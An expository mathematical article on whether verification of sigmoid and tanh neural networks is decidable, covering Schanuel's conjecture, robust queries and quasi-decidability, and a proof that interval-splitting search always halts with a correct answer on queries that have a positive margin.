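# Robust instances and quasi-decidability in the verification of sigmoid networks

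## Why is it unknown whether sigmoid networks can always be verified?

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the field of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish properties of systems. Testing runs a network on finitely many inputs, whereas a verification tool takes a whole region of inputs, usually an infinite one, and tries either to prove that none of them leads to an unsafe output or to find one that does. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) lists several properties to verify, including that a small change to an image should not change its classification, that a loan decision should not depend on gender, and that a small network should agree with the larger one it replaces.

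For some kinds of network, an algorithm can settle every verification question. Nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists for networks with sigmoid or tanh activations, and the obstacle is a problem in logic and number theory that is older than deep learning.

### Networks and queries

A feedforward network computes in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds them up together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. The output layer usually skips that last step. Verification starts after training, so the weights and biases are known rational numbers. The activation functions that matter here are these, where exp(x) is the number e raised to the power x:

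ReLU(x) = x if x > 0, and 0 otherwise

σ(x) = exp(x) / (exp(x) + 1)

tanh(x) = (exp(x) − exp(−x)) / (exp(x) + exp(−x))

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, consists of two straight pieces. The sigmoid σ increases smoothly from 0 to 1, and tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, from −1 to 1.

A verification query is the question of whether some input in a given region makes the network's output satisfy a given condition, usually an unsafe one. The answer is then "yes" if a violation exists and "no" if the network is safe on that region. The region is often a box, which limits each input to a closed, bounded interval.

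A toy network from Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, makes a convenient example. It has three inputs and computes y = 4σ(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₃)). Suppose that every input lies between 0 and 1 and that an output of 3 or more is unsafe. The query is then:

∃ x₁, x₂, x₃ : 0 ≤ x₁, x₂, x₃ ≤ 1 and 4σ(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₃)) ≥ 3

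This question can be answered by hand. The first ReLU term is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so the sigmoid's input is at most 1 and the output is at most 4σ(1), which is about 2.92. The answer is therefore no, and a rough value of σ(1) is enough to show this.

### Decidable, undecidable, open

A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if some algorithm, called a decision procedure, halts with the correct answer on every question in the class. The class is undecidable if no such algorithm can exist. Alan Turing proved this in 1936 for the question of whether a given computer program ever halts. The problem is open if nobody has proved that the class is decidable or that it is undecidable.

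Decidability is a property of a class of questions, not of a single question. For any one query, some program prints the correct answer, even if nobody knows which program it is. Sigmoid verification is open in the sense that nobody has either a method guaranteed to work for all sigmoid networks or a proof that no such method can exist. This doesn't mean that some particular network can't be analyzed.

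ReLU networks can always be verified. The constraint y = ReLU(z) is equivalent to "z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z", and both halves are linear. Bollig uses this to translate any specification of a ReLU network into linear real arithmetic, the logic of linear inequalities over the real numbers, which has a decision procedure. For a query like the one above, even a crude method works. It guesses which of the two pieces is active for each neuron, then uses linear programming to solve the resulting system of linear inequalities. A network with n ReLU neurons allows 2ⁿ guesses, so the method may take extremely long, but it always ends. Isac and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed violation is quick to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one quickly in every case.

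A sigmoid has no finite list of linear pieces to guess from. What it does have is an exact description in terms of the exponential function:

y = σ(x)

y = exp(x) / (exp(x) + 1)

(exp(x) + 1) · y = exp(x)

The same rearrangement turns y = tanh(x) into (exp(x) + exp(−x)) · y = exp(x) − exp(−x). Applying it to every neuron turns the whole query into a statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, order and exp. The real exponential theory is the set of all true first-order statements of this kind, where "first-order" means that "for all" and "there exists" range over real numbers. A decision procedure for that theory would settle every query about sigmoid and tanh networks.

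### Tarski's question and Schanuel's conjecture

The logician Alfred Tarski proved that the theory of the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order is decidable. He then asked whether it stays decidable with the exponential function added. The question has been open since the 1950s, and *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still states as a conjecture that it does.

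Adding the sine function to the theory of the real numbers makes it undecidable. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (Hankala, Hannula and colleagues, 2024) explains why: the zeros of a sine wave can be used to define the whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have whole-number solutions. This argument doesn't apply to the real exponential function, which rises steadily and has no zeros, but that doesn't prove that the theory with the exponential function is decidable.

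The difficulty with exp is proving that two expressions are equal. A computer can approximate exponentials and logarithms to any number of digits. Enough digits will reveal a difference between two expressions, but no number of digits can prove that they are equal. Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture*, give the example of testing whether a polynomial in log 2, log 3 and log 5 is positive. The obvious program computes closer approximations until the sign is clear, so it runs forever if the value is exactly zero. Ruling out this case requires a theorem about the numbers themselves.

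Schanuel's conjecture, from the 1960s, would be such a theorem if proved. The conjecture is that if complex numbers z₁, …, zₙ are linearly independent over the rationals, then some n of the 2n numbers z₁, …, zₙ, exp(z₁), …, exp(zₙ) are algebraically independent. Linear independence means that no combination of the numbers with rational coefficients equals zero unless all the coefficients are zero. Algebraic independence means that no non-zero polynomial with rational coefficients vanishes at them. Roughly, exponentials would satisfy only the algebraic relations that follow from exp(a + b) = exp(a) · exp(b).

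The Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem of 1885 covers the case in which the z's are algebraic numbers (roots of non-zero polynomials with rational coefficients). Little is known beyond that case. Nobody has even proved that e and π are algebraically independent, although this would follow from applying the conjecture to the numbers 1 and iπ.

In 1996 Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved that the real exponential theory is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. They gave an algorithm, and Karimov and colleagues stress that the conjecture is used only to show that the algorithm always halts, and that any answer it gives is correct either way. Macintyre and Wilkie also found a weaker statement that is equivalent to decidability, so a counterexample to Schanuel's conjecture would not automatically make the theory undecidable. Suppose that a system of equations in polynomials and exponentials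 has an isolated (strictly, non-singular) solution, and that another expression of the same kind is evaluated there. The weaker statement is that one can compute in advance a positive gap such that the value is either zero or further from zero than the gap. Finitely many digits of the value would then be enough to prove that it is zero.

The conjecture remains unproved. According to Karimov and colleagues, the leading number theorists of the 1970s thought it very likely true but extremely hard to prove, and little has changed since. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, March 2026) proves the theorem of Macintyre and Wilkie in a new way but still has to assume the conjecture. The main theorem of *Revisiting the Conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (D'Aquino and Eterović, 2026) also assumes it.

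### One hidden layer, and two

In *Verisig*, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) applied this theory to sigmoid networks. They wrote out the translation into exponentials for networks with any number of layers and rational parameters, and concluded that verification is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds. They also found that verification is decidable without any conjecture for networks with a single hidden layer.

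A change of variables removes the unknowns from the exponentials. A hidden neuron computes 1 / (1 + exp(−w·x − b)), where w is its list of weights and b is its bias. If d is a common denominator of all the weights, substituting zⱼ = exp(−xⱼ/d) for each input xⱼ turns exp(−w·x) into a product of integer powers of the z's. An interval for xⱼ becomes an interval for zⱼ. The only exponentials left are constants, one from each bias and one from each end of each interval. If those constants are rational, the query is a statement about polynomials, and Tarski's procedure decides it.

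The theorem of Ivanov and colleagues requires those constants to be rational. They call this condition mild because an arbitrarily small change to a network's parameters can satisfy it. But the condition is severe if the network must be verified without changing its parameters. By Lindemann–Weierstrass, exp(q) is irrational for every rational q except 0, so a network with rational biases meets the condition only if all its hidden biases are zero, and a box with rational bounds meets it only if the box is the single point 0. Isac and colleagues cite the result and report the one-layer case as decidable, but they leave out the condition.

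The condition is unnecessary. If the biases and bounds are rational, every leftover constant is an integer power of t = exp(1/D) for some integer D. Tarski's procedure can eliminate all the variables while treating t as a symbol, which leaves a finite list of conditions of the form p(t) > 0 or p(t) = 0, where each p is a polynomial with integer coefficients. Since t is not algebraic, p(t) is zero only if p is the zero polynomial. Otherwise, computing t to enough digits determines the sign of p(t). The one-layer case is therefore decidable for all rational weights, biases and bounds, without assuming a conjecture or adjusting the network.

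This method fails for networks with a second hidden layer, because they apply the exponential function to the outputs of sigmoids. For example, the value of σ(σ(x)) at x = 1 involves exp(σ(1)). The exponent σ(1) = e/(e + 1) is not algebraic, so Lindemann–Weierstrass does not apply. Schanuel's conjecture, applied to 1 and σ(1), implies that e and exp(σ(1)) are algebraically independent, which rules out any accidental equality between polynomials in the two. Deeper networks involve more numbers like exp(σ(1)).

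### The equivalence with Tarski's problem

Isac and colleagues proved that, under a broad definition of a query, verification of networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU activations is decidable if and only if the real exponential theory is decidable. A method that decided all such queries would therefore also answer Tarski's question, even though queries are more restricted than statements in the full theory, with no "for all" and no products of two unknowns.

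One direction is the rewriting shown earlier. The other requires using a decision procedure for network queries to decide the real exponential theory, whose statements can mix "for all" and "there exists". Macintyre and Wilkie had shown that it suffices to decide purely existential statements about the real numbers with the single extra function exp(1/(1 + x²)). The proof uses this result, so it only has to build that function and multiplication out of neurons.

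Both come from the logarithm. NLReLU is the activation ln(ReLU(x) + 1), where ln is the natural logarithm, so for x ≥ 1 a shift of the input gives ln(x) directly. For x between 0 and 1 the proof uses an identity in which σ⁻¹ and tanh⁻¹ are the inverse functions:

σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln(x)

When the left side is written out as logarithms, everything cancels except ln(x). Multiplication follows from ln(a · b) = ln(a) + ln(b), with separate cases for negative numbers and zero. exp(1/(1 + x²)) then follows from multiplication and the logarithm.

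The construction requires more than an ordinary sigmoid network on a box can provide. It uses NLReLU, a rare activation that Isac and colleagues left to future work to remove. The proof also relies on exact equalities. To apply an inverse function, it introduces unknowns a and b and requires σ(a) and tanh(b) to equal x exactly. ReLU neurons can express this kind of requirement as an inequality, since −ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) ≥ 0 holds only when u = 0, but the left side can reach the threshold of 0 and never exceed it. Finally, the unknowns range over the whole real line. As x approaches 0, the a with σ(a) = x tends to minus infinity, so no box contains all the values that the proof needs.

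For sigmoid or tanh networks on a box, then, the theorem establishes less than its headline suggests. A proof of Schanuel's conjecture would show that their verification is decidable. But the argument doesn't show that a decision procedure for these networks would answer Tarski's question, so verifying them could be an easier problem. Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm guaranteed to terminate with a correct answer on networks with smooth activations.

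The equivalence is cleaner for training. Hankala and colleagues studied whether some choice of weights brings a network's error on given data below a threshold. They proved that, for sigmoid networks, this question is decidable exactly when the real exponential theory is. They did not need NLReLU because the weights are also unknowns in training, so a weight times a neuron's value is already a product of two unknowns. In verification, such products have to be constructed using logarithms.

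### Verdicts without a decision procedure

Researchers still verify sigmoid networks despite this open question. Ivanov and colleagues used the fact that the sigmoid satisfies the differential equation σ′ = σ(1 − σ) to turn a network into a system that an existing tool, Flow\*, could analyse. Flow\* computes regions that are certain to contain every state the system can reach, but it is not guaranteed to decide every case.

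They tried it on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The controller had two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons each and a tanh output, so the one-layer theorem does not cover it, and the analysis had to follow the car's motion as well as the network. They split the starting positions into 13 intervals. For 12 of them, the tool proved that the car reaches the top with a reward of at least 90, taking roughly 8 to 24 minutes per interval. It failed on the last interval, where they found a starting position from which the car earned only 88, so the property was false there. In a second study, of a quadrotor flying past obstacles, the tool succeeded on all 16 starting regions.

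Every one of these regions ended with a proof or a genuine counterexample, without relying on Schanuel's conjecture, because the queries had some margin. For example, a reward of 88 when 90 is required is a clear failure, and a slight change to the network would not reverse it. Queries whose answers survive slight changes are called robust.

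## What makes a verification query robust?

Whether an answer survives slight changes depends on which changes are allowed and how they are measured. *Quasi-decidability of a Fragment of the First-order Theory of Real Numbers* (Franek, Ratschan and Zgliczynski, 2013) defines both for a broad class of formulas about real numbers, which includes network queries.

Two statements about the sine function illustrate the distinction:

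∃x : −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and sin x = 0

∃x : 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 and sin x = 1

Both statements are true, but only the first is robust. On the first interval, the sine climbs from about −0.84 to about 0.84, crossing zero on the way, and a slightly shifted or bent curve would still cross zero. On the second interval, the sine rises to 1 at x = π/2 and then falls, so increasing the 1 on the right-hand side by any amount leaves no solution.

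### The distance between two formulas

To perturb a formula, one replaces the functions in it and leaves everything else alone. Two formulas have the same structure if they differ only in their terms. Their quantifiers, the intervals over which the variables range, the "and"s and "or"s, and the symbols = and ≥ must all match. Suppose that F contains the functions f₁, …, fₚ and that G contains g₁, …, gₚ in the corresponding places. The distance between F and G is the largest gap between any function and its replacement, anywhere on the box:

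d(F, G) = maxᵢ maxₓ |fᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x)|

If the structures differ, the distance is infinite. Franek and colleagues give this pair as an example:

∃x ∈ [0, 1] ∀y ∈ [0, 1] : x² − y = xy and x = y

∃x ∈ [0, 1] ∀y ∈ [0, 1] : x² − y = xy + 1 and x = y²

The terms xy and xy + 1 differ by 1 everywhere, y and y² differ by at most 1/4, and the other terms agree, so the distance is 1.

A formula is ε-robust if every formula less than ε away from it has the same truth value. It is robust if it is ε-robust for some positive ε, and the largest such ε is its robustness radius. A robust formula is called robustly true if it is true and robustly false if it is false.

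The functions have to be interval computable, meaning that a program can enclose a function's values over a box between two bounds, and can make the bounds as tight as desired by taking a small enough box. Addition, multiplication, sine, the exponential function, ReLU, sigmoid and tanh all qualify. Any interval-computable function within ε of the original counts as a perturbation, including one with ripples that no change of weights would produce.

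A quasi-decision procedure for a class of formulas is an algorithm that returns the correct truth value of every robust formula in the class. On other formulas it may run forever, but it must never return a wrong answer. A class with such a procedure is quasi-decidable. Every decidable class is quasi-decidable, but the converse fails. Franek and colleagues prove quasi-decidability for a class that is undecidable even though all its variables range over bounded intervals. An algorithm that decided this class could also compute a fixed point (a point that the function maps to itself) of any computable continuous function from a ball to itself, and for some of these functions no algorithm can do that. Proving quasi-decidability for sigmoid networks therefore leaves Tarski's question unanswered.

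### From noisy machines to formulas

Franek and colleagues trace the approach to Fränzle's *Analysis of hybrid systems* (1999). A hybrid system combines continuous motion with discrete switching, as a room with a thermostat does, and safety is undecidable even for simple kinds of hybrid system. Fränzle found a method that can fail only on systems whose safety depends on the complete absence of noise.

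Ratschan brought the idea to logical formulas over the real numbers in 2002. *Efficient Solving of Quantified Inequality Constraints over the Real Numbers* calls a formula "stable" if its truth value survives small changes to its constants. "For all x, x² + 1 ≥ 0" is stable, but "For all x, x² ≥ 0" is not, because increasing the 0 on the right even slightly makes it false at x = 0. The paper's solver eventually finds the truth value of every stable formula. The *Program Termination* chapter in the manual for RSolver, a solver for such constraints, uses "robust" and "fragile" for the same distinction. The idea then returned to hybrid systems when *Safety verification of non-linear hybrid systems is quasi-decidable* (Ratschan, 2014) proved the result in its title for a very general class of them.

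All this work relies on an argument from engineering. Because manufacturing is imprecise, models are approximate and the environment is unpredictable, engineers leave room for error and would avoid a design whose safety depends on an exact equality. Ratschan (2017), in *Foundations of the Automatic Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems*, infers from this that the robust cases are the practically relevant ones. The earlier work on constraints goes further and suggests that only stable problems model real life meaningfully.

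The argument is weaker for neural networks than for machines. Nobody designs a trained network with tolerances in mind, and its weights do not drift once they are stored. But training from a different random start would have produced slightly different weights, and the threshold in a safety property is usually a round number that somebody picked. An exact tie between the network's worst-case output and the threshold would therefore be a coincidence, unless the construction of the network or property forces it. Franek and colleagues similarly accept that theorems people want to prove for purely mathematical reasons are often not robust.

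### The margin of a network query

Let N be a network with one output, and consider the query of whether some x in a box B has N(x) ≥ c. Written with a single term, it is:

∃x ∈ B : N(x) − c ≥ 0

Since N is continuous, it attains a largest value M on the box B at some point x\*. The answer is yes exactly when M ≥ c. A perturbation replaces N − c with a function g that differs from it by less than ε everywhere on B. Whether this can change the answer depends on how far M is from c.

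- If M > c, then g(x\*) is greater than (M − c) − ε. As long as ε is at most M − c, g(x\*) is positive and the answer is still yes. The query is robustly true.
- If M < c, then g(x) is less than (M − c) + ε for every x in B. As long as ε is at most c − M, g is negative everywhere and the answer is still no. The query is robustly false.
- If M = c, the answer is yes, because N(x\*) = c. Subtracting any positive constant from N − c changes the answer to no, so this is a boundary query.

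No larger ε works in the first two cases, because a constant shift of slightly more than |M − c| in the right direction reverses the answer. The robustness radius is therefore exactly the margin, |M − c|.

For the toy network from the previous section, M = 4σ(1) ≈ 2.924 and the threshold was 3, so the query is robustly false with a margin of about 0.076. The same network gives a boundary query on a smaller box. Let x₁ range over [0, 1/2], x₂ over [1/2, 1] and x₃ over [0, 1]. Then x₁ − x₂ is never positive, the sigmoid's input is never above 0, and the maximum output is exactly 4σ(0) = 2. The query "Can the output be 2 or more?" is therefore true, but it would become false if the network's output were lower by a billionth.

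If the unsafe condition were y > 2 instead of y ≥ 2, the answer would be no, and raising the output by a billionth would make it yes. The query is on the boundary either way. The correct answer to a boundary query is always yes with ≥ and always no with >. So with ≥, every safe network is robustly safe, because its maximum lies a positive distance below the threshold. Franek and colleagues prove more generally that every false formula in their class is robustly false. But an algorithm can't just answer yes to every boundary query, because it would first have to distinguish a margin of zero from a very small one.

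In *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026) build this asymmetry into the syntax of a logic for hybrid systems. In their robust fragment, claims to be proved use strict inequalities and assumptions use weak ones. Any state that satisfies such a claim then has a neighbourhood of states that also satisfy it, so robustness needs no explicit ε. The fragment excludes their example −x² ≥ x², which is true only at x = 0. They consider the loss small because the difference between x > 0 and x ≥ 0 has no practical significance for the physical systems they study.

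Robustness is defined by perturbing functions, but users of a network may care more about changes to its weights. For the single-inequality query, both kinds of perturbation give the same robust queries. The maximum M depends continuously on the weights, the biases and the ends of the input intervals, so small enough changes to these don't change the answer to a robust query. Conversely, changing the output neuron's bias shifts N by the same amount everywhere, and an arbitrarily small shift can reverse the answer to a boundary query. However, the margin doesn't directly give the permitted change in a weight, because later layers can magnify the effect of that change.

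### Robust queries and local robustness

Most of the literature on neural networks uses "robust" in a different sense. Bollig, for instance, calls an image classifier robust when small changes to an image do not entirely change its classification. This is local robustness, a property of a network near a given input. One checks it by posing a verification query, which may or may not itself be robust.

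A classifier with one input might assign label A if σ(x) > 1/2 and label B otherwise, so the label at x = 0.1 is A. To check whether the label stays the same when the input changes by up to r, one asks whether some x between 0.1 − r and 0.1 + r has σ(x) ≤ 1/2.

For r = 0.05, the sigmoid never falls below σ(0.05) ≈ 0.512. The answer is a clear no, so the classifier is locally robust and the query is robust. For r = 0.2, the sigmoid falls to σ(−0.1) ≈ 0.475. The classifier is not locally robust, but the query is still robust because the answer is a clear yes. For r = 0.1, the lowest value is σ(0) = 1/2, so this is a boundary query.

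### Several inequalities at once

Many properties involve more than one inequality. For these, Ratschan's work on constraints replaces true and false with a number, the degree of truth. The degree of an inequality t ≥ 0 or t > 0 is the value of t. The degree of an "and" is the minimum of the degrees of its parts, and the degree of an "or" is the maximum. The degree of "for some x" is the largest degree over all x in the box, and the degree of "for all x" is the smallest. A formula is true if its degree is positive and false if it is negative. It is stable exactly when its degree is not zero.

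The degree of a single-inequality query is M − c, and its absolute value is the margin. The absolute value of the degree is also the robustness radius for combinations of inequalities, because changing every term by less than ε changes their minima and maxima by less than ε, and shifting every term by the same constant shifts the degree by that constant.

Isac and colleagues give an example for their toy network, with all inputs between 0 and 1: can the output y lie between 0.5 and 0.75, or between 0 and 0.25? The degree of truth is the largest value over the box of

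max( min(y − 0.5, 0.75 − y), min(y, 0.25 − y) )

The output never falls below 4σ(−1) ≈ 1.076. The largest value occurs at this minimum and is 0.75 − 1.076 ≈ −0.326. The query is robustly false, and its radius is the distance from the lowest output to the nearer band.

Misclassification works the same way. Suppose that a classifier computes a score Nₖ for each label k and that the correct label is j. Some input in the box gives another label a score at least as high as j's if the maximum of Nₖ(x) − Nⱼ(x), over all x in the box and all k ≠ j, is at least zero. This is a boundary query exactly when the maximum is zero, so that some input produces a tie but no input gives another label a higher score than j.

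A condition of the form a ≤ y ≤ b has a degree of at most (b − a)/2, which it reaches if the output y can equal (a + b)/2. The radius of a yes answer shrinks as the interval narrows. When a = b, the condition becomes y = a, and a yes answer is never robust.

### The same question in different words

Robustness is a property of a formula as written, because a perturbation can change each term separately. Two formulas can be logically equivalent even if only one of them is robust.

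Franek and colleagues illustrate robustness with the equation x − 1 = 0 for x in [0, 2]. The function x − 1 rises from −1 to 1 on this interval, so any continuous function less than 1 away from it is still negative at 0 and positive at 2. By the intermediate value theorem, that function has a zero in between, so the statement is robust. Writing the equation twice, as "x − 1 = 0 and x − 1 = 0", makes the statement non-robust, because a perturbation may change the second copy to x − 1.001 = 0 and leave the first alone, and no x satisfies both. In general, a system with more equations than unknowns is never robustly true.

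Splitting the equation into the inequalities x − 1 ≤ 0 and 1 − x ≤ 0 has the same effect. A small perturbation can turn them into x ≤ 0.999 and x ≥ 1.001, which have no common solution. Ratschan's early method treated equations this way, and Franek and colleagues consider this its main weakness, since the algorithm may not halt on equations that have solutions. In the 2017 lecture, Ratschan describes this limitation as harmless in many applications, where equations either do not arise or can be replaced by |f| ≤ ε for some small ε.

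*δ-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) rewrites t = 0 as −|t| ≥ 0. This inequality is not robust either, because its left side can reach 0 but never exceed it. In the proof by Isac and colleagues, the constraint −ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) ≥ 0 can force two quantities to be equal. It is the same inequality, since ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) = |u|.

For example, if a feature x of a network's input always equals 1, substituting the constant 1 for x does not harm robustness, but writing x ≥ 1 and x ≤ 1 as two conditions in the formula makes every yes answer non-robust.

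Rewriting an inequality affects its robustness less than rewriting an equation does, but it can still matter. If N(x) ≥ c is read literally, a perturbation can move each of its two terms, N(x) and c, by ε towards the other. This halves the radius from |M − c| to |M − c|/2, but a robust query remains robust. The query "for every x in B, N(x) ≥ c or N(x) ≤ c" is true by logic alone, but its degree of truth is 0 if N(x) = c for some x in B, because a perturbation can move the first N down and the second up.

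### One equation per neuron

Encoding matters most for the network itself. A common way to write a query gives every neuron its own variable and its own equation. For the toy network this produces:

a₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

a₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₃)

a₃ = σ(a₁ − a₂)

4a₃ − 3 ≥ 0

There are six unknowns here (three inputs and three neuron values) but only three equations. In general, a network with m inputs and k neurons has m + k unknowns and k equations.

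The theorem of Franek and colleagues does not cover such a system, because the neuron-by-neuron encoding always has m fewer equations than unknowns. The theorem's basic formulas state that some point of a box satisfies a list of equations f = 0 and inequalities g ≥ 0. The list may contain any number of inequalities, but it must contain either no equations or at least as many equations as unknowns. Basic formulas can be combined using "and", "or" and "for all x in a bounded interval". The class excludes even the statement that some x and y in [0, 1] satisfy x − y = 0, which has two unknowns and only one equation.

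A query with a clear margin remains robust under the encoding. For a fixed input, k equations determine k neuron values. If each neuron's interval leaves a little room around its possible values, the equations still have a solution close to the original one after small perturbations. However, with the encoding, the theorem no longer guarantees that an algorithm will halt.

Falling outside the class does not imply undecidability either. Franek and Krcal (2014), in *Robust Satisfiability of Systems of Equations*, asked whether a system of n equations keeps a solution under every perturbation up to a given size. They proved that, for each fixed n, this is decidable in polynomial time if the domain has dimension at most 2n − 3, which allows many more unknowns than equations. A neuron-by-neuron encoding meets this condition if the network has at least three more neurons than inputs. But their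 problem contains only equations, and a verification query also has an inequality on the output.

One way to bring the query back into the class is to change the quantifier on the inputs. The new formula states that the network is safe, rather than that a violation exists: for all inputs in the box, there exist neuron values that satisfy the equations and also 3 − 4a₃ ≥ 0. The inputs are now universally quantified, so the inner formula has k unknowns and k equations, as the theorem requires. Each input determines its neuron values uniquely, so the formula means that the output never exceeds 3. It differs from the original safety claim only when the maximum output is exactly 3.

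Substitution is simpler. Bollig defines the function that a network computes as the composition of the functions of its layers. Putting each neuron's formula into the next removes all the intermediate variables:

∃x ∈ B : 4σ(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₃)) − 3 ≥ 0

This has three unknowns, one inequality and no equations, so it belongs to the class. The same substitution works for networks of any depth, because a composition of interval-computable functions is interval computable. An algorithm then only needs to bound one function, N − c, over smaller and smaller boxes.

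## Why does an interval search finish on every robust query?

Interval arithmetic bounds a function over a whole box by replacing each number in the calculation with an interval that certainly contains it. The hand calculation that bounded the toy network's output by 4σ(1) used this method, and its bound was the exact maximum.

The bounds are usually looser than this. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), which introduced the verification tool ReluVal, gives the example of a small network that computes a steering angle. Two neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. For x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5], the neurons' values lie in [11, 27] and [5, 11], so interval arithmetic puts the output in [0, 22]. But the output simplifies to x + 2y, which lies in [6, 16]. Interval arithmetic gives looser bounds because it treats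 the two neurons as independent, although both depend on the same inputs.

If an angle above 20 is unsafe, an upper bound of 22 doesn't show whether an unsafe angle is possible. Halving the interval for y gives bounds of [2, 16] for the lower half and [6, 20] for the upper half, which rule out any angle above 20. A search that keeps halving intervals this way settles every robust inequality query on a box.

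### The search

The query is whether some x in a box B has N(x) ≥ c, where c is rational. The search keeps a list of sub-boxes, which at first contains only B. It repeatedly takes the sub-box that has been on the list longest and does the following:

1. Compute an interval [l, u] that contains every value of N on the sub-box.
2. If u < c, discard the sub-box, because it contains no violation.
3. If l ≥ c, stop and answer yes, because every point of the sub-box is a violation.
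4. Compute bounds on the value of N at the midpoint. If the lower bound is at least c, stop and answer yes.
5. Otherwise, cut the sub-box in half across its longest side and put both halves at the end of the list.

If the list becomes empty, the answer is no.

Franek and colleagues prove their theorem with a cruder scheme. They cover the whole box with a grid of pieces at most 1 wide, then at most 1/2, then 1/4, and so on until the bounds prove or disprove the formula. They use this scheme only for the proof and don't claim that it is efficient. Most of their work deals with equations, which need an additional test from topology. Ratschan's solver for inequalities is closer to the search above, since it never returns to a region it has excluded. It tries to disprove the formula and its negation in parallel.

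The same search works for a query with several inequalities. Interval arithmetic can also bound the minima and maxima that appear in the degree of truth, so the search runs on that single function with a threshold of 0.

### Why sigmoid networks qualify

The search requires N to be interval computable. In full, the definition used by Franek and colleagues asks for an algorithm that takes any sub-box with rational corners and returns an interval with rational ends. It must have two properties:

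- Containment: the interval contains every value of the function on the sub-box.
- Convergence: for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that the interval is narrower than ε whenever the sub-box is narrower than δ.

The width of a box here means the length of its longest side.

A network consists of weighted sums and activation functions. Suppose a neuron computes the sum w₁a₁ + … + wₖaₖ + b, where each aᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. The sum is smallest when every aᵢ with a positive weight equals lᵢ and every aᵢ with a negative weight equals uᵢ. It is largest when these endpoints are swapped. If no incoming interval is wider than w, the interval for the sum is at most (|w₁| + … + |wₖ|) · w wide.

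The sigmoid σ is increasing, so it maps [l, u] exactly onto [σ(l), σ(u)]. Grundt, Jurj and colleagues built this rule into a general-purpose solver for arithmetic constraints in *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT* (2022). Since σ(l) and σ(u) are usually irrational, the algorithm computes them to finitely many digits, then rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. The slope of σ never exceeds 1/4, so apart from rounding, the new interval is at most a quarter as wide as [l, u]. Tanh and ReLU are also non-decreasing, and their slopes never exceed 1.

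Chaining these steps gives a bound for the whole network. Each layer's factor is the largest sum of absolute weights into any neuron times the steepest slope of the activation, and K is the product of these factors over all layers. On a sub-box of width w, the output interval is at most K · w wide, plus rounding. If the algorithm carries enough digits for rounding to add at most w, the interval is at most (K + 1) · w wide. Containment holds at every step, and convergence holds with δ = ε/(K + 1).

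*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, which introduces ReluVal, proves a similar result for ReLU networks and notes that the containment proof extends easily to tanh and sigmoid. *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (2020) lists the same three activations as meeting the slope condition this kind of analysis needs. In the ReluVal proof, cutting each input's interval into k equal parts leaves an excess width of at most 2Lw/k, where L bounds the slope and w is the original interval width. The proof's formula combines only k of the resulting boxes, but covering a region with d inputs takes all kᵈ of them. This is why halving input intervals becomes drastically less efficient as the number of inputs grows, as *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) observes.

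### No answer can be wrong

The search returns yes only after finding a sub-box or midpoint where a lower bound on N is at least c. By containment, N itself is at least c there.

The search answers no only when the list is empty. The two halves of a sub-box cover it, so cutting never loses a point. When the list is empty, every point x of B lies in some discarded sub-box, where N(x) ≤ u < c, so B contains no violation.

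This argument never mentions the margin. On a boundary query the search may run forever, but any answer that it does give is correct.

### It halts whenever the margin is positive

Let M be the maximum of N on B, reached at a point x\*, and suppose the margin μ = |M − c| is positive. By convergence, there is a δ > 0 such that the interval computed for any sub-box narrower than δ is narrower than μ.

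If M < c, the interval for such a sub-box contains a value of N, which is at most M. The interval's upper end is therefore below M + μ = c, so the search discards the sub-box. Once every remaining sub-box is narrower than δ, the list empties and the answer is no.

If M > c, the search never discards a sub-box that contains x\*, because the upper bound there is at least M. Once that sub-box is narrower than δ, the lower bound there is above M − μ = c, and the search returns yes if it has not already.

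The sub-boxes become narrower than δ after finitely many steps, because cutting the longest side eventually shrinks every side, and taking the oldest sub-box first means that every sub-box is eventually processed. The search therefore finishes, and we can run it without knowing μ or δ in advance.

Both rules matter. Suppose that N has two peaks, one of height exactly c and one higher. The query is robustly true, but a search that always continued with the newest sub-box could close in on the lower peak forever and never examine the other. A search can also fail by neglecting a coordinate. *Efficient Solution of a Class of Quantified Constraints with Quantifier Prefix Exists-Forall* (2013) points out that its own splitting rules might do this, cutting a box infinitely often without its width going to zero. Ratschan's theorem therefore assumes a "fair" strategy, one that eventually splits every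 interval.

The midpoint test is meant to find violations sooner, and the proof does not need it. In practice, the choice of test points makes a large difference. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) describes Charon, a tool that searches each region for a violation by gradient-based optimization. On 585 benchmark queries about image classifiers, Charon found violations in 123, while ReluVal, which tests midpoints, found none.

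According to the same paper, Charon's basic algorithm might never halt, because the optimizer can miss the true minimum however small the region becomes. The proof above shows that this can happen only on boundary queries if the tool examines its regions in a fair order. Every point close enough to a clear violation is also a violation, so even a poor optimizer finds one once the region around it is small enough.

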